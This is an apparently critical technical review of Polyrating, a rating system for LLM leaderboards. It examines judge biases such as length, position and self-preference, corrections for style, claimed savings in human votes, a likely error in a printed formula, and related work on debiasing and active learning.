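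Position bias varies more from judge to judge. *PRIMEAPE* reports that LLM judges favour the first answer. In *MTalk-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 4.74%, while people had one of 1.76% in the opposite direction. Swapping the answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* noticeably worsened the performance of Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 but made little difference to GPT-4o. Polyrating's figure of 38 points is therefore best treated as a measurement of WildBench's judging in 2024, and it may not hold for other LLM judges.

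The finding that position barely affects people's judgments may not hold in other settings either. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons. It found that voters favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. The second bias could change a ranking because it helps the companies whose models people already use most.

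Polyrating's six features do not include self-preference, a related bias in LLM judges. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with an answering model from its own family and found self-preference in nine. Randomising the order of the answers would not remove this bias, because the same models benefit every time.

These studies focus on length and position. Polyrating's opposite signs for readability and repetitiveness still depend on two datasets with different prompts and answers, so I would not put much weight on them.

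### Other corrections for style

Before Polyrating, Yann Dubois and colleagues had already corrected for answer length in a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, released earlier in 2024. AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare each model's answers with a fixed baseline's, and the length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long.

On 28 August 2024, a few days before the release of Polyrating, LMSYS announced "style control" for Chatbot Arena. Style control added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression, namely response length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature has one coefficient common to all models, like a shared weight in Polyrating.

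The three methods measure a difference in length between answers $A$ and $B$ differently:

- AlpacaEval: $\tanh\big((\ell_A - \ell_B)/\sigma\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences
- Style control: $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, then normalised
- Polyrating: $\log_{10} \ell_A - \log_{10} \ell_B$

LMSYS illustrates the choice with two pairs of answers, one of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and one of 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's formula treats the pairs alike because both differ by 20 tokens. Style control gives the first pair a value of 0.02 and the second 0.33, before normalisation. With Polyrating's weight for human judges, the length difference is worth about 2 points in the first pair and 39 in the second.

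Style control and Polyrating treat moderate differences in length nearly the same way. The style-control measure equals $\tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big)$, which is almost proportional to the logarithm of the length ratio until one answer is several times as long as the other. Beyond that, it levels off, while Polyrating's measure keeps growing. In Polyrating, human voters' length bias adds 131 points for an answer ten times as long as the other, and 261 for one a hundred times as long.

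LMSYS had already published fitted coefficients and the resulting changes in rank, so it is hard to accept the paper's claim that Polyrating is "the first rating system that can quantify biases" by estimating their effect on ratings. Multiplying LMSYS's coefficient for length, 0.249, by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 gives about 43 rating points for a difference of one standard deviation, assuming that LMSYS normalised the feature in the usual way. That is close to Polyrating's average influence of 41, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

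The November 2026 revision of *Polyrating* still makes the claim and names AlpacaEval as the only comparable LLM evaluation that corrects for length. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that Dekoninck and colleagues reported the effects directly in rating points, covered features such as readability and formality, and compared human and LLM judges.

In May 2026 Arena extended its own approach with terms for the two biases it had found in converted chats, and it now applies them to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Polyrating's published leaderboard has no terms for the six judge features, so it doesn't show how correcting for them would change the order of the models.

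## Using other data to save human comparisons

A developer who wants human ratings for a new task, such as legal questions, usually has few votes on that task but many votes for the same models on other tasks. Polyrating's priors let it use those other votes.

A model with a well-established base rating of 1200 also starts with a legal rating of 1200, because the prior keeps its task modifier at zero until legal votes arrive. If its first 12 legal votes alone would give a rating of 1300, a prior with a spread of 50 points keeps its legal rating at about 1220.

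If the spread is too narrow, the fit needs many votes to reflect real differences between tasks, and if it is too wide, the fit discards most of the outside evidence. Dekoninck and colleagues choose the spread by cross-validating on the task votes collected so far, and use the same value for every model.

### What a saving means

In each experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues measured Polyrating's log loss on held-out votes after giving it 10,000 human votes on the task. They then found the number of votes, $N$, that the univariate baseline needed to reach the same loss. The saving is the share of the baseline's votes that Polyrating avoids:

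$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{10{,}000}{N}.$$

A saving of 77% means that the baseline needs about 43,500 votes. The paper defines the saving as "the fraction of extra samples the univariate baseline requires", which could also mean that the baseline needs 77% more votes, or 17,700 in total. Only the first reading fits the paper's statement that Polyrating can cut costs "by up to fourfold".

If 10,000 votes are spread evenly over 114 models, each model gets about 175 comparisons and its rating has a standard error of roughly 26 points. With 43,500 votes the error is about 13 points. At the paper's price of $0.10 to $1.00 a vote, the extra 33,500 votes would cost between $3,350 and $33,500.

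| Outside data | Human votes to predict | Saving, earlier text | Saving, November 2026 | Votes the baseline needs (November figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Chatbot Arena votes | Chinese prompts | 58% | 60% | 25,000 |
| Other Chatbot Arena votes | Coding prompts | 38% | 40% | 16,700 |
| Other Chatbot Arena votes | Hard prompts | 77% | 77% | 43,500 |
| WildBench's LLM votes | Chatbot Arena | 38% | 41% | 16,900 |
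| MixEval-Hard benchmark | Chatbot Arena | 41% | 59% | 24,400 |
| Votes on Chinese and on coding prompts | Chinese coding prompts | 25% | over 25% | over 13,300 |
| Ratings of earlier versions | New versions of rated models | 38% | 39% | 16,400 |

Most of the revisions are small, but the one for MixEval-Hard changes the paper's message. The benchmark is now clearly more useful than an LLM judge, whereas the earlier text found them about equally useful. Until someone independently reruns the experiment, the safest assumption is that the benchmark's saving is between 41% and 59%.

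### Votes from other tasks

In the first three experiments, Polyrating could use every Chatbot Arena vote outside the task, while the baseline could use only the votes on the task.

Outside votes should help most when models perform about as well on the new task as they do elsewhere. This is mostly true of hard prompts. On the published leaderboard, most hard-prompt modifiers are within 20 points of zero, so the base rating already predicts performance well. Chinese modifiers are much larger, and several are more than 50 points from zero, yet the saving for Chinese is still greater than for code. This may be because log loss is averaged over votes, so the models that appear most often count most, and many of the leading models have small Chinese modifiers.

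Chinese coding prompts are rare in Chatbot Arena, although Chinese prompts and coding prompts are both common. For this experiment the rating has three modifiers, one for Chinese, one for code and one for the combination:

$$R^m(g) = R^m_{\text{base}} + \beta^m_1[\text{Chinese}] + \beta^m_2[\text{code}] + \beta^m_3[\text{both}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. With no votes on the combination, $\beta^m_3$ is zero and the prediction is the sum of the other terms. On the published leaderboard, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese model built for programming, has a base rating of 1181, 10 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Adding the modifiers for Chinese and code raises DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to 1261 and lowers GPT-4 to 1151, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2 should win about 65% of the time.

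Before Polyrating had any votes on Chinese coding prompts, its log loss was almost as low as the baseline's at the end of the experiment. This is a strong result for anyone who cannot afford to collect any votes.

### Votes from an LLM judge

Because WildBench's LLM judge has biases of its own, Dekoninck and colleagues treat LLM judging as a separate task. Each model has a modifier for LLM votes, and a shared weight accounts for the LLM judge's response to length:

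$$R^m(g) = R^m_{\text{base}} + [\text{LLM vote}]\big(\alpha_1 \log(\text{length}) + \beta^m_1\big).$$

This equation has no length term for human votes, which makes sense because the aim is to predict how people will vote, including any preference for long answers.

The modifiers should account for the LLM judge's remaining errors, but only once there are enough human votes to reveal them. Suppose the judge overrates a model from its own company by 60 points and the prior has a spread of 50. With no human votes on that model, its predicted human rating is 60 points too high. The error falls to about 30 points after 48 human comparisons and about 5 after 480. New models with few human votes are therefore the most affected by the judge's bias.

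According to *WB-Elo Computation*, WildBench's developers started each model at its Chatbot Arena rating, or at 1000 if it had none. They then converted WildBench scores into virtual comparisons and used these to update the ratings by Elo's procedure. Polyrating instead fits human and LLM-judge votes together, and its prior determines how closely the human ratings should follow the judge's.

### Benchmarks as comparisons

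MixEval-Hard is a difficult selection of questions from existing benchmarks, so its answers can be scored without asking anyone for a preference. To use it in Polyrating, Dekoninck and colleagues turn each question into a comparison between every pair of models. A correct answer beats an incorrect one, and two correct or two incorrect answers tie. With ties counted as half a win, model A's win rate against model B is

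$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{Acc}_A - \text{Acc}_B\big),$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly. If A gets 70% right and B gets 50%, A's win rate is 60%, equivalent to a lead of 70 rating points.

Easy benchmarks compress the ratings. A perfect model has a win rate of only 55% against a model that gets 90% of the questions right, which is a rating lead of 35 points. To match its 73% win rate over Mixtral among human voters, GPT-4o would need an accuracy 46 percentage points higher than Mixtral's.

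To correct for this, the paper introduces a scaling factor $W$. Its authors try different values, fit ratings to the rescaled benchmark, and keep the value whose ratings best predict the human votes in the training set. The held-out votes play no part in the choice. The rescaling formula in the paper is

$$P(A \succ B) = \min\Big(1, \frac{W}{2}\big(1 + \text{Acc}_A - \text{Acc}_B\big)\Big).$$

This can't be right as printed. Two equally accurate models should each win half the time, but the formula gives the first one a win rate of $W/2$. With $W = 1.2$, model A would beat an equally accurate model B 60% of the time, and B would beat A 60% of the time if the pair were listed in the opposite order. The intended formula may have been

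$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + W(\text{Acc}_A - \text{Acc}_B)\big),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This widens or narrows the gaps and leaves equal models at 50%. If the mistake is only in the printed formula, the reported saving is unaffected. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the benchmark's win rates depended on the order in which the models were listed.

The conversion also creates many comparisons that are far from independent. If 100 models each answer a thousand questions, their 100,000 answers become almost 5 million comparisons. The modifiers keep these from outweighing the human votes. With a prior spread of 50 points, even an unlimited number of benchmark comparisons would provide no more information about a model's human rating than roughly 48 human comparisons.

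### New versions of a rated model

Developers often release a slightly improved version of a model that already has a rating. For such updates, Polyrating adds a prior on the difference between the two base ratings:

$$R^{v_2}_{\text{base}} - R^{v_1}_{\text{base}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A new model version's rating starts near the old version's and moves away as votes come in. The idea comes from Rémi Coulom's whole-history rating, a 2008 system for players whose strength changes over time. Coulom's system lets ratings drift at regular intervals, while Polyrating allows a change only when a new version appears.

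Of the 129 models, 43 were later versions of another model. Both methods received all the votes between the other 86 models, then a growing number of votes involving the 43. This test is fairer than the others because the baseline also receives the first set of votes. The 39% saving comes from linking each version to the one before it.

Someone still has to decide which releases count as minor updates, and a developer can't always tell in advance. Dekoninck and colleagues excluded jumps such as GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, where the old rating would be a poor guide to the new one.

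### How far the savings carry over

The conference abstract says that Polyrating reduces costs by up to 41% for new models and 77% for new tasks "by leveraging existing benchmark scores". Only the 41% comes from using benchmark scores; the 77% comes from using other human votes. The experiment behind the 41% varied the number of human votes across the whole leaderboard. It did not test the more common case of adding one new model to a leaderboard whose other models already have thousands of votes.

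In every experiment except the one on new versions, the baseline's lack of outside data also makes the savings look larger. The savings show that old votes and benchmarks contain useful information, as one would expect, but not that Polyrating uses it better than a simpler method would, such as starting from the overall leaderboard and adjusting each rating as task votes arrive. Anyone who already uses a similar method should expect to save fewer comparisons.

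The percentage saved also falls as votes accumulate. For hard prompts, the outside data were worth about 33,500 votes when Polyrating had 10,000. If they were still worth 33,500 when it had 100,000, the saving would be 25%. The saving may well fall faster than that. On Chinese coding prompts, Polyrating with no task votes almost matched the baseline's final loss, but by the time it had 10,000 votes, its advantage was worth only about 3,300 additional votes. For a leaderboard the size of Chatbot Arena, the saving on its main ratings would be negligible.

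Averages also hide the models that the prior harms. Let $b$ be a model's true modifier, $\sigma$ the prior's spread and $s$ the standard error from the task votes alone. If the other ratings are known, the prior reduces the expected squared error only when

$$b^2 < 2\sigma^2 + s^2.$$

With a spread of 50 points and 48 votes, this means a modifier of less than about 87 points. ChatGLM-6B's Chinese modifier is 199. For a model with a true modifier of 200, Polyrating's typical error after 48 votes would be about 103 points, compared with 50 if it used the votes alone. A few such models barely affect the average log loss, but a company that has trained a model specifically for the new task is likely to have one. The company should probably use a wider prior for that model, or collect enough votes that the prior no longer matters.

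### Limits on cheap judgments

Other methods combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones without assuming that the two usually agree. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) uses a small set of human comparisons to estimate the errors in a large set of LLM comparisons. It gives each model a range of possible ranks, and with enough data these ranges contain the true human ranking with a chosen probability. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) similarly estimates how often one system would beat another on a random prompt, using a small sample with trusted labels to calibrate a cheap judge that scores everything.

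Polyrating is easier to apply to existing data, because the human and LLM votes can come from entirely different prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena and WildBench. But its ratings depend on the prior being reasonable, and its bootstrap intervals don't account for the possibility that the prior is unreasonable. When the same prompts can have both human and LLM votes, calibration is safer.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that no debiasing method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the LLM judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. This condition often holds for a new model that may be better than any available judge.

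Polyrating's 41% saving from LLM votes is below this limit, but the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem covers methods that use trusted labels to correct a judge's estimate of a model's performance, whereas Polyrating accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. Polyrating's saving is also an average over many models. The larger savings for hard prompts and MixEval-Hard don't contradict the theorem either, because they come from human votes and an answer key.

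*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), first circulated as *Ask the Right Comparison*, shows that comparisons alone can't separate quality from bias when a feature has a fixed value $x_m$ for each competitor. Raising the feature's weight by $c$ and lowering each competitor's rating by $c\,x_m$ leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of real LLM judgments, changing the weight didn't affect how well the model fitted the votes, so the prior alone determined the "debiased" scores. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

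Polyrating can estimate a weight for length because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. It could not estimate a single LLM judge's preference for its own company's models this way, because each model's company never changes, so human votes are needed to tell that bias from real quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* likewise proposes using at least ten trusted items to decide whether a correction is worth making. In its tests on fifteen LLM judges, correcting for bias made five cheap judges substantially better at selecting the best candidates but did not help the strongest judges.

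### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Polyrating makes better use of existing votes, but it doesn't choose which pair of models people should judge next. Active learning does this by looking for the most informative comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) tested several strategies and found that the best was picking the pair whose result was most uncertain given the votes so far. This clearly beat random selection at low and moderate levels of noise. A version that also looked one step ahead did worst.

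With a biased judge, the most uncertain comparison isn't always the most useful one. If one answer is much longer than the other, the vote reflects both the models and the judge's preference for length. We can learn more about the models by comparing answers of equal length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this by accounting for the differences between LLM and human judgments when choosing comparisons.

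These methods could be combined with Polyrating. Its outside data would provide a first estimate for each model, and new votes could go to the models with the least certain estimates. This would be worth trying for someone starting a leaderboard for a new task, but we don't know how many votes the combination would save. Dekoninck and colleagues drew their votes from an existing dataset, so their experiments couldn't measure this.

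### The software

Dekoninck and colleagues released Polyrating in a Python library that also includes Elo, Glicko and other rating systems. It can let ratings change over time, and it has an approximate mode that refits only recent periods when a full fit would be too slow. The package includes scripts for downloading the data and reproducing the main results. Its listed output files cover all the experiments on saving human comparisons except the one on new model versions.

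For a small evaluation, the work of choosing features and linking model versions by hand could cost more than the votes it saves.

The ETH Chess Club, the only regular user named in the documentation, uses the library for its own ratings and tournaments. LMArena designed its own package, Arena-Rank, so that users can prepare a dataset once and then fit many ranking models to it.
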